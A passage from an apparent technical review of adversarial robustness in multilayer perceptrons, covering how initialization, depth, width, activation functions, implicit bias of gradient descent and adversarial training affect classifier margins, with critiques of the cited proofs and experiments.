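Zhu and colleagues chose an average because a Lipschitz constant describes only the most extreme case. They also wanted to exclude the effect of how well a network has learned its task.

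### When depth helps and when it hurts, according to the bounds

Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on 𝒫/ε for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values (lazy training). The table omits constant factors and uses d for the number of inputs, o for the number of outputs, m for the width and L for the number of weight matrices.

| Initialization | Weight variance in the first, middle and last layers | Upper bound on 𝒫/ε |
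|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d, 1/m, 1/m | (√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)) · 0.71^(L−2) |
| He | 2/d, 2/m, 2/m | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| NTK | 2/m, 2/m, 1/o | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

NTK stands for "neural tangent kernel", a theory of very wide networks that uses this scaling. In each bound, the term without an exponential describes the random initial network. It comes from multiplying the layers' average factors, as in the single-layer calculation. The exponential term bounds how much training can add.

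Under LeCun initialization, the bound shrinks exponentially with depth because of the factor 0.71^(L−2). For very wide networks, going from one hidden layer to nine reduces it by a factor of 16. Under He and NTK initialization, the bound grows with depth at a fixed width m, roughly like L^1.5 once L³ is much larger than m. If m is much larger than L³, the exponential term vanishes and depth has no effect on the bound. An initialization with variance above 2/m would make the bound grow exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness under LeCun initialization and hurts it under the other two.

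This conclusion does not carry over to margins. Dividing every weight of a He-initialized network by √2 gives a LeCun-initialized network, and without biases the two classify every input identically. With nine hidden layers, the LeCun network's score and gradient are 1/32 as large, so it looks 32 times as stable even though its margins are the same. Any difference in margin between the two initializations must therefore arise during training. Zhu and colleagues note that the shrinking signal makes deep LeCun networks hard to train.

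As the width m grows, the exponential term rises to a peak at m = L³/2 and then falls. The researchers call the rise the "under-parameterized" regime, in which width hurts robustness, and the fall the "over-parameterized" regime, in which it helps. These terms usually compare the number of parameters with the number of training points, but the bound does not contain the number of training points. With constants ignored, the peak for ten weight matrices is at a width of 500. On MNIST, such a network has about 2.4 million parameters, 40 times the number of training images, so it is already over-parameterized by the usual definition.

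The bound improves on two from 2021, by H. Huang and colleagues and by B. Wu and colleagues, which grow like √m as networks widen. But the improvement depends on a doubtful step in the proof. Zhu and colleagues calculate the average change that training makes to the gradient from the probability that this change exceeds δ, for every δ ≥ 0. Their estimate of that probability applies only when δ is above a threshold, which is about √(2m/d) for He initialization. Below it, their formula gives a negative number for the squared distance that the weights have moved. Bounding the probability by 1 over this uncovered range would add a term that also grows like √m. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish that width helps under lazy training.

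### Small initial weights

Zhu and colleagues also study training that moves the weights far from their initial values, relative to their initial size. They prove that very small initial weights are enough for this, such as weights with a standard deviation of 1/m² when m is much larger than L². For networks with one hidden layer, they then derive a bound on perturbation stability early in training. This bound falls steadily as the width grows, and falls faster when the initial weights are smaller.

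With such small weights, the network's initial output is close to zero. For m = 1,024 hidden units and weights of typical size 1/m², it is about 10⁻¹¹ on an input of length 1. The proof bounds the gradient by summing, over all units, the size of the output weight times the length of the input weight vector. For inputs of length 1, the same sum also bounds the score, so the theorem covers a stage at which all scores are still close to zero and the network has not yet fitted its labels. The theorem also requires m to be much larger than n², which is 3.6 billion for the full MNIST training set.

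### What the experiments measured

Zhu and colleagues tested the bounds by training MLPs on MNIST, with 11 widths from 16 to 16,384 and 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 hidden layers. They trained each network for 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, then measured its perturbation stability.

With He initialization, the measure rose and then fell with width at every depth. It increased with depth under He initialization but decreased with depth under LeCun initialization. Networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights had much lower values than He-initialized ones, and their values fell steadily with width. The scale of these small initializations mattered less than the theory predicted, so the researchers suggest that their bound may be loose. Convolutional and residual networks showed broadly similar trends, with larger differences between depths in the convolutional ones.

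These trends agree with the bounds, but they describe the size of gradients, and the experiments did not include attacks or certificates. Perturbation stability is also not divided by the score. A LeCun network with nine hidden layers starts with scores 32 times smaller than those of its He counterpart, so its gradients could still be smaller after 50 epochs even if its margins are no larger. The decrease with width is more informative, because under He initialization the initial scores are about the same size at every width. It also agrees with the larger attack distances that von Berg and colleagues found in wider MLPs.

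### How initial weights can survive training

Initial weights can affect the margin of a trained network if training leaves some of them unchanged. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so they keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. These weights have no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can use them by brightening the pixel.

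Weights left over from initialization can shrink a linear classifier's ℓ2 margin without changing its accuracy on clean images. Suppose training gives the weights on the informative pixels a total length of 1 and an image a score of 1, and another 100 pixels are always black, so their weights keep their initial values. If these leftover weights have a standard deviation of 1/28, the whole weight vector has length 1.06 and the image's margin is 0.94. If they were ten times as large, the length would be 3.7 and the margin 0.27. An attacker who can only brighten pixels could still use about half of the leftover weights. The same thing happens in any direction of input space along which the training data do not vary.

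Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, mainly study networks that process graphs, but they extend their theory to fully connected networks. They prove that, after t epochs of gradient descent, a perturbation of length ε changes the output on average by at most

ε × the product over layers of (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖),

where W₀ is a layer's initial weight matrix, W\* is the matrix that training converges to, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Larger initial weights and longer training both raise this bound.

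The bound is too loose to predict much, since 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰ after 100 epochs. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate makes the bound grow roughly linearly with t. Even without the factor 2ᵗ, multiplying the norms of the layers exaggerates the effect of depth. A square He-initialized matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2.8, so the product of the norms for five such layers is about 181, although together the layers leave the length of a typical perturbation unchanged.

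If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), the effect of the initial weights in the bound shrinks toward zero as training continues. But an MLP's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, because swapping two hidden units gives different weights with the same loss. The theorem does not show that longer training makes MLPs less robust. The supporting experiments on training time used graph networks, and the MNIST results of von Berg and colleagues suggest that longer training can increase an MLP's margins.

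Ennadir and colleagues compared orthogonal, uniform, Kaiming (He) and Xavier initialization on MNIST. Clean accuracy was similar, but accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and clean accuracy cannot explain it. It could still partly reflect the attack, which took 100 steps of size 0.1, each as large as the radius. Testing with smaller steps or a robustness certificate would show how much of the gap is due to a difference in margins.

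### Depth in networks that detect intrusions

Two studies by Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy test the effect of depth with actual attacks. Their MLPs detect malicious network traffic from features of each connection, such as its duration or the number of packets. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* applies FGSM to intrusion detectors with 78 inputs and to MNIST classifiers with the same hidden layers. The networks have one to five hidden layers, with widths of 64, 64-128, 64-128-128, 64-128-512-128 and 64-128-512-128-64. The table gives parameter counts for the intrusion detectors, calculated from these widths.

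| Hidden layers | Parameters | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.08 | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,121 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,505 | 88.5% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30,017 | 43.1% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 145,217 | 53.9% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 153,409 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

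Without an attack, all five detectors found at least 99.9% of the malicious traffic. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, the network with one hidden layer found 70% and the deepest found none. Nearly all the errors were malicious connections classified as harmless, so the deeper networks' decision boundaries seem to lie closer to the malicious examples.

On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 35.3% with one hidden layer to 50.1% with four. elShehaby and Matrawy consider the effect of depth to be small for images. They suggest that 784 inputs make even a shallow network vulnerable, while a network with 78 inputs starts out more robust, so depth can reduce its robustness more. The MNIST results are weak evidence about whether depth helps or hurts. Clean accuracy was below 91%, although other researchers' MNIST networks with only 32 units per layer reached 95%. FGSM may also work less well on deeper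 networks, whose decision boundaries can be more curved.

The widths also change, so size could explain some of these differences. But size alone does not fit the pattern well. Adding the fourth hidden layer multiplied the parameter count by almost five without reducing detection, while adding the fifth raised the count by only 6% and detection at ε = 0.1 fell to zero. The study gives one figure per network, with no spread over random seeds, so the difference between one network and the next may be due to chance. A fairer test would keep the width fixed, as in the 1,024-unit MNIST networks of Weng and colleagues, where attack distances showed no clear trend with depth.

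### More features, activations and attacks

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) extends the same pair's earlier work to about 2,200 configurations. The configurations differ in the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of input features (12 to 123), the activation function, and whether training uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start.

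The average attack success rate, the share of attacks that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, rose with depth for all three attacks and at every radius. The trend on this kind of data is therefore not specific to FGSM. Dropout made little difference. Every network in the baseline comparison had clean accuracy above 99.5%, so unequal clean accuracy cannot explain the rise with depth.

The 2,200 results are less independent evidence than their number suggests. Five depths, six feature sets, three activation functions and dropout on or off make 180 different networks. Unless the researchers also retrained these with new random seeds, most of the results come from attacking the same networks in different ways. The hidden layers again have 64, 128 or 512 units, so width still varies with depth.

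#### The number of features

Attack success generally rose as the number of features, d, grew from 30 to 123. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theory predicts such a rise, since vulnerability proportional to √d would double over that range. Giving the 93 extra features zero weight turns any robust network for 30 features into an equally robust network for 123. The rise therefore results from training, not from a limit on what the larger networks can represent.

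At ε = 0.1 and 0.3, however, networks with 12 features were easier to attack than networks with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that, with so few features, any perturbation changes something important. The additional features may also move the classes farther apart, because adding features can increase the ℓ∞ distance between two examples but never reduce it.

#### The activation function

Attacks succeeded much less often on ReLU networks than on networks with tanh or ELU, which maps an input z to z if it is positive and to eᶻ − 1 if it is negative. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking, because ReLU's slope is exactly zero for negative inputs. If they are right, ReLU's advantage may come from weaker attacks rather than larger margins. An attack that uses only the predicted labels, or exact verification of the smaller ReLU networks, could settle the question.

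The same doubt affects the study's main recommendation, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and about 30 features. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for adversarially trained ReLU networks with four or five hidden layers and all the features. The networks differ in depth, number of features and training method, so the comparison does not show that a shallow design can replace adversarial training.

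The researchers also report that attacks barely reduced the confidence of deep networks but greatly reduced that of shallow ones, and conclude that deep networks make confident mistakes. They define confidence as the probability the network gives to the correct class. A confident mistake should make that probability fall sharply, so the small drops are hard to reconcile with high attack success. They would make sense if the researchers instead measured the probability of the predicted class, whether or not it was correct.

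#### Perturbations that no traffic could produce

In both studies, the attacker changes the numbers that the classifier receives, not the traffic itself. Many of these numbers depend on one another. For example, the average packet size can't change unless the total number of bytes or the number of packets also changes. The 123 features also include yes/no indicators for the application protocol and destination region, and an attack can set these indicators to impossible values such as 0.1.

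*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* defends perturbing features instead of traffic on the grounds that any change to real traffic ends up changing the features. But many points in the ε-ball match no possible connection, and some of the added vulnerability of networks with more features may come from such points. A real attacker might also pad or delay packets enough to leave the ball. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that gradient attacks are impractical against deployed detectors, because outsiders rarely have access to the model. Their results are better evidence of how close the decision boundary lies to the data than of how easily an intruder could escape detection.

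## What gradient descent learns and how the activation function changes it

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data perfectly, and the resulting networks can differ greatly in robustness. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, a tendency called its *implicit bias*. When the data form well-separated clusters, implicit bias leads ReLU networks with one hidden layer to fragile solutions, even though robust solutions exist for the same networks. A different activation function can change which kind of solution training finds.

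### Ten clusters, averaged or told apart

Suppose the data form ten tight clusters whose centers are perpendicular unit vectors. We can choose coordinates so that center k has a 1 in coordinate k and zeros elsewhere. Clusters 1 to 5 are positive and clusters 6 to 10 are negative. Any two centers are √2 apart, so no classifier can be robust at all ten centers beyond an ℓ2 radius of √2/2, or about 0.71.

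Two ReLU units are enough to classify all ten centers correctly:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + x₅) − ReLU(x₆ + … + x₁₀).

Each unit's weight vector points toward the average of one class's centers. The score is 1 at every positive center and −1 at every negative one. An attacker who starts at center 1 can lower each of the first five coordinates by 0.1 and raise each of the other five by 0.1:

- The input to the first unit falls from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
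- The input to the second unit rises from 0 to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- The score is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

This perturbation has length √(10 × 0.1²) = 1/√10, or about 0.32, and a slightly longer step in the same direction flips the answer. With K clusters, each coordinate needs to move only 1/K, so the perturbation has length 1/√K. For 100 clusters, the network fails at a radius of 0.1, although the centers are as far apart as before.

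A network that responds to each cluster separately can do much better. One example is

g(x) = ReLU(x₁)³ + … + ReLU(x₅)³ − ReLU(x₆)³ − … − ReLU(x₁₀)³.

After the same attack, the first term is still 0.9³ = 0.73, while the five negative terms add up to 0.005. The shortest successful attack lowers x₁ to ½ and raises one negative coordinate to ½, which is halfway to another center. Its length is 0.71, so this network is as robust as any classifier can be.

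Without the cubes, giving each cluster its own unit is not enough. If the ten units are plain ReLUs, lowering x₁ by 1/6 and raising all five negative coordinates by 1/6 brings the score at center 1 to zero, with a perturbation of length 0.41. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a similar example and shows that negative biases help. The unit ReLU(2x_k − 1) stays off until x_k exceeds ½, so small changes to the other coordinates have no effect. With ten such units, the score at center 1 stays positive for every perturbation shorter than 0.5.

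### Why small weights favor averages

Vardi and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose the network is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the loss is logistic or exponential, and training has reached a point where the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of this problem:

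minimize half the sum of the squared weights, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

At a stationary point, no small change of the weights improves the objective to first order without breaking a constraint. Researchers call this the maximum-margin problem, where "margin" means the score relative to the size of the weights, not a distance in input space. The two are equivalent for a linear classifier without a bias but can conflict for a network with hidden units, as the ten clusters show. The table gives the smallest weights, including biases, with which each kind of ReLU network scores 1 or −1 at every center.

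| Network | Half the sum of squared weights | Perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units, class averages | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| 10 units, no biases | 10 | 0.41 |
| 10 units, negative biases | 22.4 | 0.5 |

More robust networks need larger weights. This alone does not prove that training ends at the averages, because gradient flow can stop at a stationary point whose weights are not the smallest. A proof has to show that every stationary point is fragile.

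### Every stationary point is fragile

Vardi and colleagues proved this for training inputs that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. They multiply each training input by its label of 1 or −1, add up the results, and scale the sum to a length of about √(d/n). Subtracting this vector from any training input labeled 1, or adding it to any labeled −1, flips the sign of the network's output. A network with one unit per training point and suitable biases would withstand perturbations of order √d, about √n times as long.

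The proof follows the attack from a positive training input:

1. At a stationary point, each unit's weight vector is a combination of the training inputs that activate it. Inputs whose label matches the sign of the unit's output weight enter with a plus sign, and the others with a minus sign.
2. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the attack lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one.
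3. Some of the negative units may be off at the start. They cannot be far below their threshold, however, so a short first part of the step switches them all on.
4. The negative units together must be strong enough to give every negative training input a score of −1. The rest of the step therefore increases their output enough to bring the score from 1 to −1.

Gradient flow does not end at the robust network because it does not produce the biases that network needs. At a stationary point, a unit's bias is the sum of the coefficients that multiply the training inputs in its weight vector. If a positive unit responds to only one training input, with coefficient λ, its weights contribute λd at that input and its bias is λ. For d = 784, the bias is positive and less than 1% of the unit's input, whereas a robust unit needs a large negative bias.

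The result holds for any width and any initialization, provided training classifies all the points correctly. It also explains why adversarial examples can transfer between networks, since the same vector works against every network that gradient flow might reach. The main restriction is the size of the data set. With 784 dimensions, the theorem covers up to 261 exactly perpendicular training inputs, but only about five randomly chosen ones.

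In experiments, the effect extended well beyond this range. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using up to d^1.5 points, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a single vector much shorter than √d was enough to flip the network's predictions on all of these points. When n was equal to d, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 had almost no effect on how long this vector had to be. The widest networks had far more hidden units than training points, so robust weights existed, and the law of robustness did not rule out a smooth fit.

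This seems to disagree with von Berg and colleagues, who found that attacks had to move images farther to fool wider MLPs. But they used networks with four or eight hidden layers and batch normalization, and stopped training at 99% accuracy, whereas Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Images are also far from perpendicular. The theorem therefore shows only that extra width does not always help.

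### From training points to clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centers of length √d, and the training set can be much larger than the input dimension. They prove that the stationary points classify nearly all new inputs correctly, but that one fixed vector of length on the order of √(d/k) flips nearly all of those classifications. Some network with k or more units would withstand perturbations of length √d/8. Implicit bias therefore prevents harmful overfitting here but also leads to fragile networks.

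Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the network to a linear classifier. In the ten-cluster example, the score x₁ + … + x₅ − x₆ − … − x₁₀ separates the classes, but it is sensitive to changes in all ten coordinates. A robust network would be sensitive, near each center, only to changes along that center's own direction. The trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, is still sensitive to all the directions. The fragility does not come from the data, since a nearest-neighbor rule would be far more robust when the clusters are tight.

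For ten exactly perpendicular clusters, the explicit conditions of this theorem require about 3,400 input dimensions if the typical distance from a point to its center is 1, and about 51 million if that distance is about as large as the length of the centers.

### Gradient descent reaches the averages

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyze ordinary gradient descent step by step to describe the trained network, which the theorems about stationary points do not do. They fix the output weights, half positive and half negative, and train only the hidden layer. After finitely many steps, the weight vector of every positive unit is close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centers, and likewise for the negative units and negative centers. The network then classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at radii of order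 √(d/k).

All the hidden units therefore share only two directions, and widening the layer just adds more units with those directions. Similar redundancy can occur when a wide layer uses few of its dimensions to represent features.

The proof requires exactly perpendicular cluster centers of equal length, a similar number of clusters in each class, and very small initial weights. For k clusters, the input dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training points at least of order k⁷. With the unspecified constants set to 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions and ten million training points. Li and colleagues say that they chose these conditions to make the calculations work and that weaker ones may suffice. Their experiment supports this. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training points and ten hidden units, each unit aligned about equally with all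 five centers of its class.

Li and colleagues assume small initial weights, while the result of Frei and colleagues holds for any initialization. But Li and colleagues describe the network after a finite number of steps. Convergence to a stationary point can be extremely slow, so a result about the limit may not describe the network when training stops.

### Telling the network about the clusters

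Li and colleagues also prove that training with more detailed labels can solve the problem. They train a network to predict each input's cluster, then add up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. Under similar assumptions, gradient descent on these labels aligns each unit with a single cluster center. The resulting two-class network withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

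The robust result depends on which solution gradient descent reaches, as well as on the labels. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but is still fragile. In the ten-cluster example, its output for cluster 1 is ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅), and the other outputs have the same form. At center 1 this output is 2, the other positive outputs are 1 and the negative outputs are 0, so the answer is right. But each output responds to all the centers in its class, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can make a negative output match the output for cluster 1. With 100 clusters, a length of 0.19 is enough.

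The experiments compare networks trained on two classes with networks trained on ten. Training with ten labels gave higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD on synthetic clusters, where the networks were the small ones of the theory. It also did so on MNIST digits, grouped into odd and even, and on CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two sets of five classes, but those networks were ResNet18s, not MLPs. In another CIFAR-10 test, Li and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 30 hidden units on the features of a pretrained ResNet18. Its units learned averages of classes when trained with two labels and mostly individual classes when trained with ten, so something like feature averaging does occur on features of real images.

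The robustness experiments may underestimate the benefit of detailed labels because they combine the ten outputs by adding and subtracting raw scores, while the theorem uses probabilities. Adding raw scores from ten perfect cluster detectors gives the plain ReLU network without biases, which fails at a radius of 0.41. Converting the scores to probabilities suppresses the small ones, as cubing does, and can bring the radius close to 0.71.

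### A polynomial activation function

Cluster labels are often unavailable. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-class labels and change the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU network computes

f(x) = the sum over units of vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹,

where wⱼ is a unit's weight vector, vⱼ is its output weight and p is at least 1. With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network. The division keeps the output in proportion to the size of wⱼ, as in a ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, the unit's output equals the ReLU output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ θ, where θ is the angle between the input and wⱼ.

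This factor penalizes units that point between clusters. The average of five perpendicular centers is at 63 degrees to each of them (cosine 0.45). With p = 3, a unit pointing along this average keeps only a fifth of its ReLU output at each center, while a unit pointing straight at one center loses nothing, so averaging requires larger weights. To score 1 or −1 at all ten centers with p = 3, half the sum of squared weights must be 22.4 in the two-unit network but still only 10 in the ten-unit network. With p = 2, both need 10.

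#### How the units turn

Min and Vidal explain the difference by analyzing early training, when the weights are still tiny and change mainly in direction. A unit with a positive output weight turns toward a weighted sum of the centers that activate it. In this sum, positive centers have positive weights and negative centers have negative weights, with magnitudes proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of each center's angle with the unit.

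Take a unit with direction (0.8, 0.6) that responds only to clusters 1 and 2, both positive:

- With p = 1, the two centers pull equally. The unit turns toward (0.71, 0.71), the average.
- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which is the direction the unit already has. It does not turn.
- With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. The unit turns toward (0.87, 0.49), closer to cluster 1, and this strengthens the pull of cluster 1 further.

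A power above 2 therefore amplifies small initial differences between units until each one settles on a cluster.

#### What is proved

In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal prove that a network built from class averages fails at a radius of about 1/√K, and that one built from separate clusters with p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of radius up to nearly √2/2. They also prove that, early in training on data consisting only of the exact cluster centers, units near the class average move closer to it when p = 1 and away from it when p is at least 3. They conjecture that training ends at these two kinds of network, and their experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with 2,000 hidden units and initial weights of about 10⁻⁷, agreed with this.

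Li and colleagues then proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting, with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for every p above 2. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, in which each cluster is a normal distribution around its center.) If the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow reaches a network that withstands perturbations close to √2/2 without training on adversarial examples. The paper also proves that no classifier can do better, because at a radius of √2/2 an attacker can defeat any classifier on at least as large a share of inputs as the smaller class contains, which is half in the ten-cluster example.

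The proof assumes squared loss and equally many training points from each cluster. It also assumes that every center has at least one initial unit clearly closer to it than to the other centers of its class. Random weights do not satisfy this last condition, because in high dimension they are nearly perpendicular to all the centers. In experiments, training still led to the robust network from small random weights, but not from large ones. The failure with large weights is consistent with the fact that leftover random weights shrink the margin in directions where the data do not vary.

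#### Results on real data

Min and Vidal tested the idea on MNIST with networks of 500 hidden units, after subtracting the average image and rescaling each input. They used ordinary Kaiming initialization instead of the tiny weights used in the theory. In classifying digits as odd or even, robust accuracy rose with p. The units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that the gain arose because the hidden outputs varied more across images than in the ReLU network.

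Robustness also improved on the usual ten-digit task, where each digit is its own class, so the argument about hidden clusters does not directly apply. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Attack | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
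| ℓ2, radius 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| ℓ1, radius 5 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| ℓ1, radius 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, and runs differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, so neither unequal accuracy nor chance can explain the pattern. The attack might explain part of it. The slope of zᵖ is nearly zero when z is small, so barely active units contribute almost nothing to the gradient, although a larger step could make them matter. At z = 0.1, for example, the slope of z⁴ is 0.004, compared with 1 for ReLU. Min and Vidal used APGD, a strong version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for their ℓ∞ attacks, but they report no certificates, so the true robust accuracies for higher p could be lower than those in the table.

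Even if the reported gain is accurate, it is smaller than the gain from adversarial training. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the network with p = 4 is robust on at most 63.7% of test images, while the adversarially trained MLP that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly was robust on 90.3%. However, the polynomial network needs no attacks during training, and the two methods could be combined.

Min and Vidal also trained polynomial networks on features from a pretrained ResNet152. They grouped the 256 classes of the Caltech256 image dataset into ten arbitrary superclasses, so each superclass contained many clusters. Both clean accuracy and robustness rose with p. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of cluster structure in pretrained features to build classifiers with robustness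 certificates.

Training stalls if the power p is too large. Each unit then responds only to inputs that point almost exactly along its weight vector, so nearly all outputs and gradients are close to zero.

### Whether saturation moves the boundary or hides the gradient

A saturated sigmoid or tanh unit barely responds to changes in its input, so saturation could in principle make a network robust. In the ten-cluster example, a steep sigmoid that switches on at x_k = ½ suppresses small changes much as a ReLU with a negative bias does. Ten such sigmoids could therefore classify the clusters robustly.

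Training does not necessarily find robust networks. Min and Vidal (2025) trained networks on data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The tanh network, the ReLU network with one hidden layer, a deeper ReLU network and a linear classifier were all fragile. A polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 came close to the optimal radius.

This may be because tanh(z) is almost equal to z near zero, so a network with small initial weights starts out linear. Every training point then contributes to every unit's gradient, and all the weight vectors turn toward the same line, which has the direction of the sum of the positive centers minus the sum of the negative ones. If they stay on that line, the score depends only on the input's position along it. The decision boundary is then flat, and the margin at each center is 1/√K, as for a linear classifier. If the units saturate later in training, the score changes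 on either side of the boundary, but the boundary does not move.

#### Sigmoids of different steepness

Bečková (2024), in the thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, studied saturation more directly. She trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 sigmoid units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The activation function was

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

with "temperatures" T from 1/64 to 16. At low temperatures the sigmoid is nearly a step, and most units are saturated from the start. Bečková expected these networks to be less robust. Instead, FGSM at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 failed more often on them than on networks with high temperatures.

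Changing the temperature does not change which functions a network can represent, so any real difference in margins must come from training. A sigmoid of temperature T gives the same output as an ordinary sigmoid with its weights and biases divided by T. A temperature of 1/64 is therefore equivalent to starting the first layer with weights 64 times as large and taking larger steps. Large initial weights give some reason to expect smaller margins on MNIST, where the weights on always-black pixels keep their initial size.

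Bečková concludes that the low-temperature networks seemed robust only because saturation masked their gradients. Changes in robustness during training support this. At low temperatures robustness stayed almost constant, while at high temperatures it fell as the networks learned, presumably because their gradients became more useful to the attack.

Surprisingly, the gradients had not vanished. Their typical size was not consistently smaller at low temperatures, and it did not predict whether attacks succeeded. A steep sigmoid can have a large gradient that is valid only over a short distance. At T = 1/64, the slope is below 1% of its peak when a unit's input is more than 0.1 from its threshold. With first-layer weights of about 1/28, an FGSM step of 0.1 per pixel can move a unit's input by up to about 2.8. The gradient therefore reflects the few units near their thresholds and does not account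 for the many others that the step could switch.

A second attack used the gradient only to choose one to three pixels, then tried setting each to black or white. The advantage of low temperatures disappeared on two sets of color images, where the networks were convolutional. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with low temperatures still looked the most robust. This could mean that saturation gives the MLPs some real protection against changes to a few pixels, or that misleading gradients led the attack to choose the wrong pixels.

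The evidence for gradient masking in the MLPs is good but not conclusive. Szegedy and colleagues showed that an ordinary sigmoid MLP can have misclassified points very close to every training image, so S-shaped units do not reliably produce large margins. The ranking of activation functions also varies between studies. In intrusion detection, for example, attacks succeeded less often on ReLU networks than on tanh networks. Running a label-only attack and CROWN at each temperature could show whether the decision boundary moves away from the data as the units become steeper.

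## Training for robustness and layers with built-in limits

A researcher can make a network robust by training it to minimize the loss over whole balls instead of single points, or by using layers that cannot magnify a perturbation, whatever their weights.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of adversarial training as

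minimize, over the weights, the average of max L(x′, y) over all x′ in the ε-ball around x.

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. One step goes as follows:

1. Run PGD from a random start in the ball around each input of the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the points PGD found, keeping the original labels.
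3. Move the weights a little against that gradient.

Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights using the gradient at the worst point in the ε-ball. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, a step that lowers the loss at that point also lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

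The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an ℓ∞ margin of 1 at the positive input (2, 1). At a radius of 1.2, the attack moves the input to (2, −0.2), where the score is −0.4. With logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on this point changes the hidden weights to (1.12, 0.99) and (0.88, −0.99) and the output weights to 1.11 and −0.87. This raises the margin to 1.20. The same step on the clean input, where the score is already 2, would raise it only to 1.04. After the step on the attacked point, the worst point moves to (0.8, −0.2), with a score of about −0.01. Because the worst point can move whenever the weights change, the attack has to run again at every step.

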